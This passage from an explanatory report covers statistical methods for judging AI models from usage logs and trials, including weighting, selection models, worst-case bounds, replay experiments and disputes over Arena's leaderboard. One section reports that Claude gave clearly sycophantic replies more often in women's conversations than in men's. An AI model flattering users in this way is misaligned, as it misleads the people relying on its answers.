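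Dropout could have biased the result. About 26% of the one-day group left before the final survey, compared with 14% of the two-week group, probably because the two-week group stood to earn a bonus of $80 and the one-day group less than $6. But dropout would need to be very selective to explain the whole effect. If leavers were alike in both groups, their loneliness would need to have fallen about 0.85 standard deviations more than stayers' did, which is implausible over two weeks. If only the one-day group's leavers differed from those who stayed, a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations would be enough. Zhao and colleagues got similar estimates after reweighting the data to account for dropout, but reweighting corrects only for differences they had recorded.

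Participants also knew how long they were giving up AI, and some may have made more effort to see people because they expected to feel isolated or thought the researchers wanted them to. Two weeks after the trial, the two-week group was still less lonely, by 0.16 standard deviations. By then that group also felt more competent, a difference that had not been significant when the two weeks ended. This fits the worry that AI use lowers people's sense of capability, but only 442 people answered the later survey.

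Trials that give people a chatbot have had different results. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) assigned people either to talk to a companion chatbot or to play word games for at least ten minutes a day over three weeks. The chatbot had no significant effect on loneliness or social health, although after one and two weeks its users reported a stronger desire to connect with others.

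| Trial | What the researchers randomised | Result for loneliness |
|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | Text or voice, and the topic | Slightly lower with voice |
| *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* | Companion chatbot or word games | No significant difference |
| *AI for Proactive Mental Health* | AI wellbeing programme or control group | Fell faster with the programme |
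| Zhao and colleagues | 14 days or one day without AI | Fell more after 14 days without AI |

These results are compatible, because a programme designed to improve wellbeing can reduce loneliness even if a general assistant slightly increases it. Ten minutes with a new AI companion may also affect loneliness less than months of asking ChatGPT instead of a colleague. Zhao and colleagues found that giving up AI reduced loneliness more among people who had been using ChatGPT for longer, but they found no such pattern for daily minutes of use. This may partly explain why minutes of use were so weakly related to wellbeing in Anthropic's survey.

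### Which claims about harm the evidence supports

Logs are good evidence of how often users encounter something that might harm them. Anthropic classified 2.9% of Claude conversations as "affective", a category that includes people seeking emotional support. 虎嗅网 reports that in Anthropic's more recent data, from spring 2026, 8% of women's conversations contained clearly sycophantic replies, compared with 2.6% of men's. The gap was 6.1 percentage points when averaged by user, and fell to 2.3 points after Anthropic adjusted for the type of conversation. The unadjusted gap shows that women received more flattery, and the adjusted gap is better evidence about whether Claude treated women and men differently in similar conversations, but neither shows whether the flattery harmed anyone.

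Linking logs to surveys can identify groups who are doing badly. If heavy users are lonelier, a company has reason to offer them support whether or not its chatbot made them lonely. But this correlation doesn't show that reducing everyone's use would make them less lonely.

Zhao and colleagues' trial supports a causal claim of that kind, but only for people who would accept $40 a week to give up AI. Those who depend on it most would be the least willing to do so, just as METR's keenest developers avoided working without it. A few people could also suffer large harms that don't show up in the average effect. If a chatbot contributed to a serious crisis for one user in 10,000, a trial with 625 participants would probably not include a case.

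A company could avoid some of these problems with a trial that offers a random half of consenting users a tool for limiting their use, without requiring anyone to stop. Detecting an effect of 0.1 standard deviations would take about 1,600 people in each group if everyone who received the offer cut back. If only one in five did, the average effect would be a fifth as large and each group would need about 40,000 people. OpenAI and Anthropic have enough users for this, but they would also have to survey people who stopped using the product.

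## Statistical corrections for self-selected tasks

In the earlier example of 1,000 tasks, users brought a model 480 of the 600 easy tasks, of which it completed 432, and 40 of the 400 hard ones, of which it completed 12. The success rate in the log was therefore 85%, while the true rate across all 1,000 tasks was 66%. Statisticians have several ways to estimate the true rate from such a log, all of which rely on some assumption about the other 480 tasks, which nobody brought. Strong assumptions give a single number, while almost no assumptions give a range nearly 50 percentage points wide.

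### Weighting records by their chance of reaching the log

Inverse-probability weighting counts each record as 1/p tasks, where p is the chance that a task of that kind reaches the log. Easy tasks had an 80% chance, so each recorded one stands for 1.25 tasks. Hard tasks had a 10% chance, so each stands for ten. The estimated number of successes is

432/0.8 + 12/0.1 = 540 + 120 = 660

out of 1,000, which is the true rate of 66%.

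To correct for self-selection by weighting logged tasks, the analyst must know how hard each one was and what share of their tasks users submitted at each level of difficulty. The shares must come from outside the log, for example from a survey, a work diary or an employer's records. Weighting also assumes that, among equally difficult tasks, whether a user submits one is unrelated to whether the model would succeed at it.

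Errors in small submission probabilities distort the estimate most. Suppose the analyst thinks that 5% of hard tasks reached the log when 10% did. The 12 hard successes then count as 240, and the estimate rises to 78%. Some analysts divide by the sum of the weights instead of the known number of tasks. That sum would now be 1,400, giving 56%. The two formulas agree when the submission rates are right, so a large gap between them suggests that the rates are wrong.

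Weighting also reduces precision, because the corrected estimate relies heavily on 40 hard records. Its standard error is about 3 points, twice that of the uncorrected 85%. By a standard formula from the statistician Leslie Kish, the 520 weighted records give about as much precision as 210 equally weighted ones. *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* explains that Kish's formula measures only the precision lost to uneven weights, not any selection bias that remains after weighting.

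### Private knowledge and missing kinds of task

If users know something about their tasks that the log doesn't record, weighting can make the estimate worse. In the earlier variant where all 40 logged hard tasks are successes, weighting raises the estimate from 91% to 94% (540 + 400 = 940 successes) because it counts each of the least representative records ten times.

Morandi and Viswanathan measured this kind of failure in simulated ratings of language models' replies. They weighted the ratings by how often users rated each topic, then varied how much more likely dissatisfied users were to leave a rating.

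| Dissatisfied users are likelier to rate by a factor of up to | Error of the plain average | Error after weighting by topic |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (equally likely) | 2.5 points | 0.2 points |
| 3 | 18.0 points | 11.8 points |
| 10 | 36.3 points | 24.6 points |
| 30 | 43.0 points | 31.2 points |

When only the topic affected who left a rating, weighting by topic was almost exact. When satisfaction also affected who left one, weighting removed about a third of the error. The test also left out 49% of the replies, because their prompts didn't resemble enough others to form a topic. A company that used the same procedure would get estimates only for its common kinds of request.

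Correction was also only partial in a study of real logs. Yin and Ogut compared how much their estimates varied between releases of Anthropic's data before and after they weighted occupations by their share of US jobs. Weighting removed 51% of the spread between releases for employment, 32% for wages and 15% for labour-force participation. Yin and Ogut attribute the rest to changes in which tasks people bring within each occupation and to errors in classifying conversations, neither of which occupation weights can correct.

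Weighting can't recover the overall success rate without overlap, the condition that every kind of task in the target population has some chance of appearing in the data. If users never submit hard tasks, p is zero for those tasks and the weight 1/p is undefined. The analyst can estimate 540 successes among the 600 easy tasks but learns nothing about the 400 hard tasks. Dividing 540 by 1,000 gives 54%, which counts every hard task as a failure, while dividing by 600 gives 90%, the success rate for easy tasks alone. The overall rate could be anywhere from 54% to 94%, the rate if every hard task succeeded.

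A single hard task in the log would barely help, because it would have a weight of 400, and the estimate would be 94% if the model succeeded and 54% if it failed. An analyst in this position does better to claim only that the model succeeds on 90% of easy tasks.

### Heckman's selection model

The economist James Heckman developed a method for cases where people act on private knowledge. *Sample Selection Bias As a Specification Error* (Heckman, 1979) applies it to women's labour supply. Researchers see wages only for women who have jobs, and those women may differ from other women in ways that also affect what they could earn.

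For a chatbot, the outcome might be a quality score for the model's work. The model has two equations:

score = βx + e

a user brings the task if γz + u > 0

Here x describes the task, and z contains everything on record that affects the user's decision. The term e covers all other influences on the score, and u covers all other influences on the decision. If users privately sense which tasks will go well, e and u are correlated. Heckman's method assumes that e and u follow a joint normal distribution, with u scaled to a standard deviation of 1. The average score among the tasks that users bring is then

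βx + ρσλ, where λ = φ(γz)/Φ(γz)

In this formula, ρ is the correlation between e and u, σ is the standard deviation of e, φ is the height of the standard normal curve at a given point, and Φ is the area under the curve to the left of that point. The selection bias, ρσλ, grows as users bring a smaller share of tasks. λ is 0.35 when they bring 80% and about 1.75 when they bring 10%. In the 1,000-task example, private knowledge would therefore distort scores on hard tasks five times as much as those on easy ones.

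The analyst first estimates λ for each record from a model of which tasks users bring, then adds it to an ordinary regression as another variable. Heckman called selection bias a specification error because leaving λ out is like omitting any other relevant variable. When the outcome is simply success or failure, analysts use a related pair of equations. Both methods require descriptions of the tasks that users didn't bring, but not their outcomes, and a chat log alone contains neither.

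In practice the method also needs an instrument, something that changes whether users bring a task but doesn't affect whether the model succeeds at it. A price cut might qualify, or a setting that makes the model the default tool. Suppose a company turns on this setting for a random half of its customers, and each half has 400 hard tasks. Without the setting, users bring 40 hard tasks and the model succeeds at all of them. With it, they bring 200 and the model succeeds at 110. The two halves are otherwise alike, so the setting brought in about 160 extra tasks, and the model succeeded at about 70 of them, a success rate of 44%. The drop from 100% to 44% suggests that users had been choosing tasks they expected to go well.

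Another 200 hard tasks stay out of the log even with the default on. If the model succeeded on 44% of those too, its rate on all hard tasks would be 49%, but the true rate in the example is 30%. Heckman's method estimates success on the unlogged tasks by extending a normal curve beyond the logged ones. The data can't be used to confirm that the curve has the right shape there.

Good instruments are also rare. Anthropic changed its prices at least twice during the 14 months that Yin and Ogut studied, but it also moved through five versions of Claude, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Opus 4.6. A new model affects success directly, so a price change made at about the same time can't serve as an instrument. Even an isolated price cut might affect success by attracting less experienced users who write poorer requests. A randomised default is a more convincing instrument, if it doesn't also change how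 much of the user's material the model can see.

### Worst-case bounds

The economist Charles Manski took the opposite approach and asked what the data establish if the analyst assumes nothing about the missing cases. The 1,000 tasks include 444 known successes and 480 unknown outcomes. If every missing task would have failed, the true rate is 44.4%. If every one would have succeeded, it is 92.4%. In symbols, with S = 1 for a task on record and Y = 1 for a success, the true rate lies between

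P(S=1) × E[Y|S=1] and P(S=1) × E[Y|S=1] + P(S=0)

The width of this range equals the share of tasks that are missing, P(S=0), which is 48 points here. Collecting more records doesn't narrow it unless they cover a larger share of the tasks. Chen, Simchi-Levi and Xiong (2026), in *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data*, derive the same result for ratings with more than two levels. If 10% of customers leave a rating on a scale from one to five stars, the average for all customers could lie anywhere in a range 3.6 stars wide.

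In the 1,000-task example, users brought 720 tasks to the better model and 552 succeeded, so its true success rate across all 1,000 tasks lies between 55.2% and 83.2%. That whole range falls within the first model's bounds, so a raw comparison of the two logs can't establish which model is better.

A mild assumption can narrow the range a lot. If, at each level of difficulty, users tend to bring the tasks the model is more likely to complete, then the model would complete the tasks they leave out no more often than the recorded ones. The upper bound then falls from 92.4% to 66%, the weighted estimate. If users instead tend to bring the tasks on which they are stuck, 66% becomes the lower bound. So an analyst who knows only the direction of the selection can tell whether the true success rate is above or below the weighted estimate.

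Chen and colleagues use language models to narrow the range for missing customer ratings. When a customer leaves no rating, the company may still have a transcript of the conversation, and a language model can guess from it whether the customer was satisfied. The guesses can be inaccurate, but among equally satisfied customers, the errors must follow the same pattern whether or not the customer left a rating.

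Suppose that among customers who left a rating, the language model labels 80% of satisfied customers and 30% of dissatisfied ones as satisfied. Among customers who left none, it labels 65% as satisfied. If q is the true share of satisfied customers in that group, then 0.8q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.65, which gives q = 70%. If ratings ran from one to five stars and the model still gave only a yes-or-no label, many mixtures of ratings would fit the same 65%, so the method would give a range instead of a single figure.

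In tests on real customer-service dialogues with partly simulated data, these ranges were about 89% narrower than the worst-case bounds, and their midpoints were about 41% closer to the truth than estimates from older methods. The assumption about errors seemed to hold, since once the researchers knew the true rating, the language model's guesses added little or nothing to predictions of who would leave one. A company couldn't run that check on its own missing ratings. The assumption could fail if effusive customers both leave more ratings and sound more satisfied than they are. The method needs a transcript, so it can help with unrated conversations but not with tasks that users never brought to the AI.

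Grading errors widen the bounds. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) shows that having a panel of language models vote can't remove this uncertainty, because the models may make the same mistakes. Researchers need to compare the grades with verified outcomes to bound how often the grader is wrong. Suppose this comparison shows that a grader passes 90 to 100% of true successes and fails 70 to 90% of true failures. If it passes 85% of the logged tasks, the true success rate among those tasks could be from 79% to 94%. Including the 480 missing tasks gives an overall range of 41% to 97%.

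### What a million records are worth

Some logs cover such a small share of the target population that worst-case bounds are useless. If a log contains one task in a thousand, the bounds are 99.9 points apart. The identity introduced earlier gives a way to ask what a more modest amount of selection would do. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, writes it as

error = ρ × √((N − n)/n) × σ

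As before, n of the N tasks are on record, and σ is the outcome's standard deviation. The correlation between success and being on record is ρ, which Meng calls the data defect correlation.

Suppose a log holds a million of a billion tasks and ρ is 0.005. The square root is about 31.6, so the error is 0.158σ. A simple random sample of 40 tasks has the same standard error, σ/√40, so the million records are about as informative as 40 random tasks. If the true success rate is 66%, the rate in the log is 73.5%. A standard 95% confidence interval around that figure would extend less than a tenth of a percentage point either way, so it would miss the true rate by more than seven percentage points.

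In a log this sparse, even a correlation of 0.005 is not negligible. It means that the log contains 1.11 of every thousand tasks the model would complete and 0.78 of every thousand it would fail, so successes are about 1.4 times as likely to be logged. That much selection is plausible when users avoid tasks that look hopeless. Correlations are small here mainly because almost every task is missing, whatever its outcome. In the 1,000-task example, where the log contains over half of the tasks, the correlation is 0.43.

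Error depends on coverage as well as selection. Meng compares a 1% survey with a 60% response rate to an administrative dataset that covers 80% of the population. The administrative dataset has the smaller error unless its data defect correlation is more than about 26 times the survey's. At 50% coverage, the threshold falls to about 13. A company's log has similarly high coverage for claims about its own traffic, but not for claims about all the work people could give to AI.

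Weighting can reduce ρ, but Meng doubts that it can reduce ρ enough. To match a random sample from a billion tasks, the remaining correlation would have to be about 0.00003, and errors in estimated weights are usually much larger than that. If the weights fail to reduce the correlation, they increase the estimate's error, because uneven weights add another factor to the identity.

An AI company can't calculate ρ from the log alone. Election pollsters can calculate it after the votes are counted, and Meng suggests using values from one election to judge the next. A company could similarly estimate ρ once by grading a random sample of tasks, then reuse the estimate. But ρ may change when the model does. In the 1,000-task example, it falls from 0.43 to 0.10 after the better model's release because users start bringing more hard tasks.

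*Big data, big problems* (2021), a defence of a large COVID-19 survey, objects that Meng's measure leaves out errors other than sampling bias, and that ρ can change when selection has not. The survey was meant to detect trends quickly in small areas, which a large sample can do if its bias is steady. This defence is weaker for AI logs if each new model changes the bias.

### Outcomes that depend on an earlier decision

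Sometimes one person's decision determines which outcomes anyone can observe. Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) give the example of bail in *The Selective Labels Problem*. A court learns whether a defendant fails to return only if the judge releases that defendant. An algorithm trained on released defendants therefore has no outcomes for those who were jailed, and the judge may have noticed things in court that the written record leaves out.

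The same problem arises when people screen the work of AI systems. Engineers learn whether AI-written code fails in production only if a reviewer accepts it. A 5% failure rate among accepted changes could reflect a good model or a strict reviewer. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D’Amour, 2025) describes the general difficulty of testing a new system with data from the decision process that the system is supposed to improve.

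Lakkaraju and colleagues use differences in leniency between decision-makers. Suppose a company assigns AI-written changes to reviewers at random. A lenient reviewer accepts 80 of 100 changes. A strict one accepts 60 of 100, and five of those 60 later fail. To find out whether an automatic reviewer would do better than the strict one, the company can have it rank the lenient reviewer's 80 accepted changes by risk and reject the riskiest 20. If three of the remaining 60 failed in production, the automatic reviewer did better than the strict one at the same acceptance rate.

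This comparison uses only outcomes the company has observed. It requires the reviewers to receive similar work, and it can't test a tool that accepts more than 80% of changes. It also assumes that the tool would have rejected the 20 changes that even the lenient reviewer turned down.

If every reviewer rejects a certain kind of change, weighting can't recover its failure rate, a problem known as lack of overlap. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) notes that some cases are so easy for experts to reject that they never appear among the observed outcomes. It proposes treating decisions on which experts consistently agree as though they were outcomes. That is reasonable if the experts are reliably right, but less so if they all formed their opinion of AI-written code using an older model.

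More recent work still needs such assumptions. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026), which studies the trade-off between an algorithm's fairness and accuracy, gives bounds for cases where the decision-maker had information that is missing from the record. It gives a single estimate only by assuming that the decision-maker had no such information and that overlap holds.

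### Sensitivity analysis

Sensitivity analysis starts by assuming no private knowledge, then calculates how the estimate changes as the analyst relaxes that assumption toward the worst case. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) does this by assuming a limit on how much average outcomes can differ between observed and unobserved cases with the same recorded characteristics.

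In the 1,000-task example, the analyst can vary how often the model would succeed on the left-out tasks, compared with logged tasks of the same difficulty:

| Success on left-out tasks, compared with logged tasks of equal difficulty | Estimated overall success |
|---|---|
| 10 points higher | 70.8% |
| The same | 66.0% |
| 10 points lower | 61.2% |
| 20 points lower | 56.4% |
| 30 points lower | 51.6% |

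Each 10-point difference changes the estimate by 4.8 points, because 48% of the tasks are missing. The claim that the model succeeds on most tasks is fairly secure, because it would be false only if the model failed all the missing hard tasks and more than half of the missing easy ones. The claim that it succeeds on at least 60% of tasks is much weaker, since a difference of 13 points would make it false.

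An analyst can't tell from the table which row is right. When users can foresee which hard tasks the model will solve, the model succeeds on all the logged hard tasks but only 22% of the unlogged ones, a difference of 78 percentage points. An analyst who considered only differences of up to 30 points would then exclude the true difference. The chosen range needs support from other evidence, such as how well users predict the model's success when researchers ask them to.

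The company could also measure the left-out tasks directly. If it ran the model on a random 100 of the 480, about 45 would succeed. Combined with the 444 known successes, that gives an overall estimate of 66%, with a margin of error under 5 points. The method works regardless of how users chose which tasks to bring, but it requires a list of the left-out tasks. An employer might have such a list for its invoices, but a chatbot company doesn't have one for everything its users do. Randomisation is similarly useful when people choose between models. Jin and Syrgkanis (2026) prove in *The Partial Testimony of Logs* that, under certain conditions, a small experiment and replayed outputs can establish each model's value without relying on the log.

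### Carrying a result to another population

Even a correct estimate applies only to the population it describes. An employer may want to know how a model tested by another firm would perform on its own staff's tasks. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, call a causal result transportable if researchers can calculate it for a new population from experiments in the original one and observations in both.

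Their main example is a treatment trial in Los Angeles whose results researchers want to apply to New York, where people are older. If the treatment has the same effect at each age in both cities, they can take the effect for each age group in Los Angeles and average the effects using New York's age distribution. With x for the treatment, y for the outcome and z for age, the formula is

P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) P\*(z)

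The asterisk marks New York, and "do(x)" means that researchers assign the treatment instead of letting people choose it. If a model succeeds on 90% of easy tasks and 30% of hard ones at one firm, the same calculation predicts 48% success at a second firm where 70% of tasks are hard. This assumes that the second firm's hard tasks are as hard for the model as the first firm's, and that its staff write equally good requests.

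Reweighting goes wrong if the recorded variable is only a proxy for the one that matters. Pearl and Bareinboim imagine that researchers know people's language skills but not their ages. If people in New York and Los Angeles differ in language skills but not in age, a result from one city applies unchanged in the other, and reweighting by language skill would introduce an error.

Prompt length could mislead an AI company in the same way. Suppose that at the first firm, 80% of hard tasks and 20% of easy ones come with long prompts. The model then succeeds on 46% of tasks with long prompts and 81% of those with short ones. A second firm has the same tasks, but its software pastes standard instructions into most requests, so 80% of its prompts are long. Reweighting the first firm's results by prompt length predicts a success rate of 53% at the second. If the extra text doesn't affect the model,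 the true rate is still 66%.

Researchers can't detect this mistake from the figures for prompt length and success, because a firm with harder tasks could have the same share of long prompts, and for that firm reweighting would help. Pearl and Bareinboim therefore have researchers draw a diagram of what causes what and mark each place where the populations might differ. If researchers mark no difference in how the model handles tasks of a given difficulty, they are assuming that it handles them the same way in both firms. They can then use the diagram to work out whether the result is transportable and which formula to use.

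Reweighting by a variable that the model affects requires a different formula. Conversations may be long because the model keeps failing, so an analyst who treats conversation length as a fixed feature of the task would mix the model's performance into the correction. Pearl and Bareinboim discuss a medical equivalent, a biological marker that the treatment changes on its way to affecting a disease. The simple age formula is wrong for such a marker. In the case they analyse, the correct weights are the marker's distribution among people in the new population who received the same treatment. For a chatbot, the analyst would need to observe how long conversations run when the second firm's staff use the same model, and by then the firm could also grade a random sample of the results.

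## Comparing models when users choose the model

Users decide which model gets which task, and their reasons often affect whether the task succeeds. This confounds comparisons of two models' success rates in a log, so the model with the higher rate may not be the better one.

Anthropic's March 2026 Economic Index report shows how people match models to tasks. Paying Claude.ai users could choose any class of Claude model, and 51% of their use was on Opus, then the most capable. The share was 55% for computer and mathematical tasks and 45% for educational ones. For every extra $10 in the hourly wage of US workers who do similar tasks, the Opus share rose by 1.5 percentage points on Claude.ai and 2.8 points on the API. Anthropic suggests that some people switch to Opus because they notice better results, while others stay with the default, Sonnet, to avoid reaching their usage limits.

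A task's wage is only a rough guide to its difficulty, but the pattern suggests that people use the stronger model for harder work. Users may also differ in skill. Long-standing users' conversations succeed more often, so if these users prefer one model, its success rate will partly reflect their skill.

### How a better model can have a worse record

Suppose a log contains 100 tasks for each of two models. Users gave most of the hard tasks to the stronger one.

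| | Hard tasks | Easy tasks | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger model: tasks | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Stronger model: successes | 48 (60%) | 19 (95%) | 67 (67%) |
| Weaker model: tasks | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Weaker model: successes | 8 (40%) | 72 (90%) | 80 (80%) |

The stronger model does better on both kinds of task, but its overall success rate is 13 points lower. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. If both models had attempted all 200 tasks, the stronger one would have succeeded on 77.5% and the weaker one on 65%.

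The log reverses the models' ranking only if users sort their tasks quite sharply by difficulty. With these success rates and equal numbers of hard and easy tasks, the stronger model looks worse only if it gets more than about 65% of the hard tasks and less than 35% of the easy ones. If it got 55% of the hard tasks and 45% of the easy ones, like the Opus shares for computing and education, the log would still show it about 8 points ahead, instead of the true 12.5. But Anthropic's categories are broad, and people may sort more sharply within them, for example by using Opus for a difficult bug and Sonnet for a one-line fix.

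Software that chooses the model can cause the same reversal. *Causal methods for LLM development and evaluation* (2026) describes a routing system that sends harder queries to a larger model, which then looks worse in the log. This case is easier to correct because the company knows what information the router used. The company can also have the router randomly send a few queries of every kind to each model, which ensures overlap.

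When users choose the model, the log often doesn't record their reasons. Jin and Syrgkanis describe a reader who likes concise prose, picks a model known for it and rates its summaries highly. A developer's familiarity with a project may also affect both which coding assistant they use and whether its fix works. Comparing models on tasks of equal difficulty would not remove either problem.

### Combining a small experiment with replayed outputs

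Jin and Syrgkanis propose combining three sources of data. A large log records what happened when users chose their own models. A small experiment assigns models at random and collects scores for their outputs. A simulator replays stored prompts, with any material that came with them, through each model to show what it would have produced. Companies also use replay to forecast misbehaviour, but here it supplies only the outputs, and the scores come from the experiment.

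The method uses a causal graph with five variables. X is the context, U is everything about the user that the log doesn't record, A is the model, M is its output and Y is a score from 0 to 1. U affects both A and Y, so raw comparisons of models are misleading. The method also assumes that U doesn't affect M once X and A are fixed, and that A affects Y only through M.

Let r(x, m) be the average score in the experiment for output m in context x. The value of model a in that context is then

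q(x, a) = E[r(x, M)], with M drawn by replaying model a on context x

Averaging q(x, a) over all contexts gives the model's overall value.

The proof begins with random assignment, which makes the model unrelated to U among people with the same context. The output depends only on the context, the model and chance, so it is also unrelated to U. The people who see a given output are therefore typical of everyone with that context, so r(x, m) is the average score the whole group would give that output. This average still applies if a company later assigns model a to everyone, as long as people would score the same output the same way. We can use replay to find how often model a produces each output, and weighting the average scores by those frequencies gives q(x, a).

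For example, suppose hurried and thorough readers ask for a summary of the same article in equal numbers. A short summary satisfies 90% of hurried readers and 50% of thorough ones. In the log, 80% of the people who received the short summary are hurried, because hurried readers tend to choose this model for its short summaries, so it satisfies 82% of them overall. In the experiment, half the recipients are hurried, and it satisfies 70%. If a long summary satisfies 60% in the experiment, and replay shows that the model writes the short one three times out of four, the model's value for this article is 0.75 × 70% + 0.25 × 60%, or 67.5%.

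This calculation doesn't use the log. The log can still make the estimates more precise. Few outputs occur twice, so the analyst needs a statistical model to predict scores for new ones, and thousands of logged scores may help to fit that model. But logged scores don't make the comparison valid, however many there are.

Replay is also less essential than Jin and Syrgkanis suggest when they write that their method needs both the simulator and the experiment. Their theorem covers only models that took part in the experiment, and for those models the average score under random assignment is already a fair estimate. Replay is useful because experiments are small. If 200 people each try one of 20 models, each model gets about ten scores. Replay lets the analyst use scores for one model's outputs to judge similar outputs from another.

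The theorem relies on five assumptions:

| Assumption | What it requires | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| A1: randomisation | Chance alone decides who gets which model in the experiment | Users switch back to their favourite |
| A2: valid replay | Replay produces the same range of outputs as real use, and the experiment covers that range | The company stored the prompt but not the attached file |
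| A3: consistent scores | The same user would give the same output the same score in the log, in the experiment and after a wider release | Users score a famous model generously when they see its name |
| A4: no hidden effect on outputs | The user affects the output only through the recorded context | The user sends further messages |
| A5: matching contexts | The experiment's contexts represent the population of interest | Only hobbyists volunteer |

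### Tests of six ways to use the log

Jin and Syrgkanis compared six methods of predicting scores. They measured each method's "regret", the average loss in score from using the model it recommends for each context instead of the best model. The table shows, for a test on news summaries, the average percentage by which each method's regret exceeded that of the best method in each setting.

| Method | How it uses the data | Extra regret |
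|---|---|---|
| Pooling | Combines log and experiment, choosing the weights that best predict held-out experimental scores | 4.8% |
| Log only | Ignores the experiment | 7.9% |
| Corrected log | Uses the experiment to correct predictions from the log | 7.9% |
| Experiment only | Ignores the log | 8.8% |
| Pooled correction | Starts with predictions from the log, then uses both sources to fit the remaining error | 24.0% |
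| Log features | Learns from the log which features of outputs to use, then fits them to experimental scores | 77.6% |

Jin and Syrgkanis first ran a semi-synthetic test, using real articles but generating the scores from a known formula. Pooling the log and experimental data was best in 12 of 24 settings, including all six with 20,000 log records and 20 experimental scores. With 20,000 log records and 100 experimental scores, using the experiment alone was best in all five settings where hidden preferences influenced users' choices.

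With only 2,000 log records, methods that used the log had beaten the experiment-only method in those same five settings. The experiment-only method's results don't depend on the log, so the other methods must have done worse with ten times as many records. The gaps were at most about 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1, and chance may explain some of them, but a larger log didn't guarantee better recommendations.

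The summary test used 48 articles and 20 summarising systems, and an AI judge scored the results. With 2,000 log records, raising the number of experimental scores from 20 to 200 cut the experiment-only method's regret from 0.0170 to 0.0121, slightly below pooling's 0.0128. The experiment-only method doesn't use the log, but with 20 scores its regret was 0.0170 in the runs with 2,000 log records and 0.0140 in the runs with 20,000. This difference is probably due to chance, and it is larger than many of the gaps between the leading methods.

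The log-only method did well at recommending models despite the confounding, because a recommendation depends only on which model scores highest, and a bias that raises every model's score equally does not change that. Although the log-features method was the worst at recommending models, it was the best at estimating their average scores. With 20,000 log records and 100 to 800 experimental scores, its typical error was 0.020, compared with 0.048 for the log-only method.

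The last test used fixes that AI agents had written for real software bugs. When the score covered only qualities such as a fix's size and focus, not whether it worked, the log-features method had 0.0039 less regret than the better of pooling and log only. When a working fix counted fully toward the score, the method had 0.0415 more regret than the better of those two. In 20 of the 25 settings, the best two methods differed by no more than 0.0015 in regret, so the definition of success mattered more than the choice between them.

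Jin and Syrgkanis simulated users' choice of model in all three tests, so their results don't show how much confounding real logs contain. They recommend confirming any decision with a live randomised trial.

### Why long conversations break the method

The theorem covers a single request and reply. In a longer conversation, assumption A4 fails because the user's later messages depend on their skill, patience and taste. Suppose two programmers send the same request to the same model and get the same faulty code. One points out the faulty line, while the other writes only that the code doesn't work. The model's final answers will probably differ, even though the original context and the model were identical.

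Treating the later messages as part of the context doesn't solve the problem, because they respond to what the original model wrote. An analyst who has another model continue from those messages may, for example, be giving it a complaint about code that it didn't write and perhaps wouldn't have written.

A company can avoid this by randomly assigning a model for the whole conversation and scoring the result, without any replay, but it then needs enough users to compare the models directly. *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms* (2026) suggests a design in which two models prepare replies, but the user sees and rates only one of them, chosen at random. Users don't have to read two long answers, though satisfied and dissatisfied users may still differ in how often they leave a rating.

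### What public arenas randomise

The best-known randomised comparison of models is Chatbot Arena, a public website launched in 2023 and now called Arena. Anyone can enter a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site chooses the models, which removes the confounding that arises when users pick a favourite. It then ranks them with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each model i a strength πᵢ so that

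P(i beats j) = πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ)

On the leaderboard's scale, a model with a 100-point lead should win about 64% of the time.

People still choose whether to take part and what to ask. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the arena's users are disproportionately developers and that prompts are limited to 12,000 characters, which excludes some long documents. One released set of 33,000 conversations included dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none about Chaucer. The mix of prompts also changes over time, with Russian prompts rising from 1% of the total in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024.

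The mix of prompts can decide the ranking even when models are assigned at random. Suppose one model wins 60% of votes on coding prompts and 45% on everything else. It wins 52.5% overall if half of the prompts are about coding, but 48% if only a fifth are. The result is valid for the arena's prompts, but a hospital or law firm would need to reweight it to match its own prompts or run its own test.

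Arena's policy page, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, states that reweighting keeps scores unbiased regardless of how often the site selects each model. Reweighting corrects for which models the site compares, but not for who votes or what they ask.

### The dispute over private testing

Singh and colleagues also found selection by model developers, who could test several versions anonymously and publish only the score of the one they released. Meta tested 27 versions before launching Llama 4 in 2025, and Google tested 10 between January and March. Several of the researchers disclosed that they worked at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard.

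Choosing the highest of several scores biases the result upward, because the highest score is likely to reflect luck as well as ability. To demonstrate this, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097.

Arena correctly replied that the identical copies' scores were within the margin of error. If the scores' intervals of roughly 20 points either way are 95% intervals, two identical models should differ by at least 17 points about a quarter of the time. But companies that publish only their best score benefit from this random variation. With intervals that wide, the highest score among 27 identical copies would be about 20 points too high on average.

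The size of the bias in practice is less certain. Singh and colleagues give two figures for the gain in their simulation, about 100 points from testing 10 versions and about 50 points from testing 20. Arena objected that these figures depend on an arbitrary assumption about how much the versions differ. Its own estimate was about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes arrive.

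New votes remove the effect of luck but not a real advantage with the arena's voters. Arena considers it good that companies can find their best model this way, but the version that voters like best may not be the best for other work. Willison (2025) quotes the arena's statement that Meta had customised the Llama 4 model on its leaderboard "to optimize for human preference". The arena then added the publicly released version separately.

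Companies can also train their models on the arena's prompts. Singh and colleagues trained a small model on different mixtures of data. As the share from the arena rose from zero to 70%, the model's win rate against a Llama model on a set of 500 arena prompts rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Its score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell slightly, from 66.5% to 65.9%. A large gain on arena prompts therefore need not carry over to a different kind of test. Arena pointed out that an AI judge, not human voters, had decided the wins, so the experiment doesn't show how many leaderboard points such training would add.

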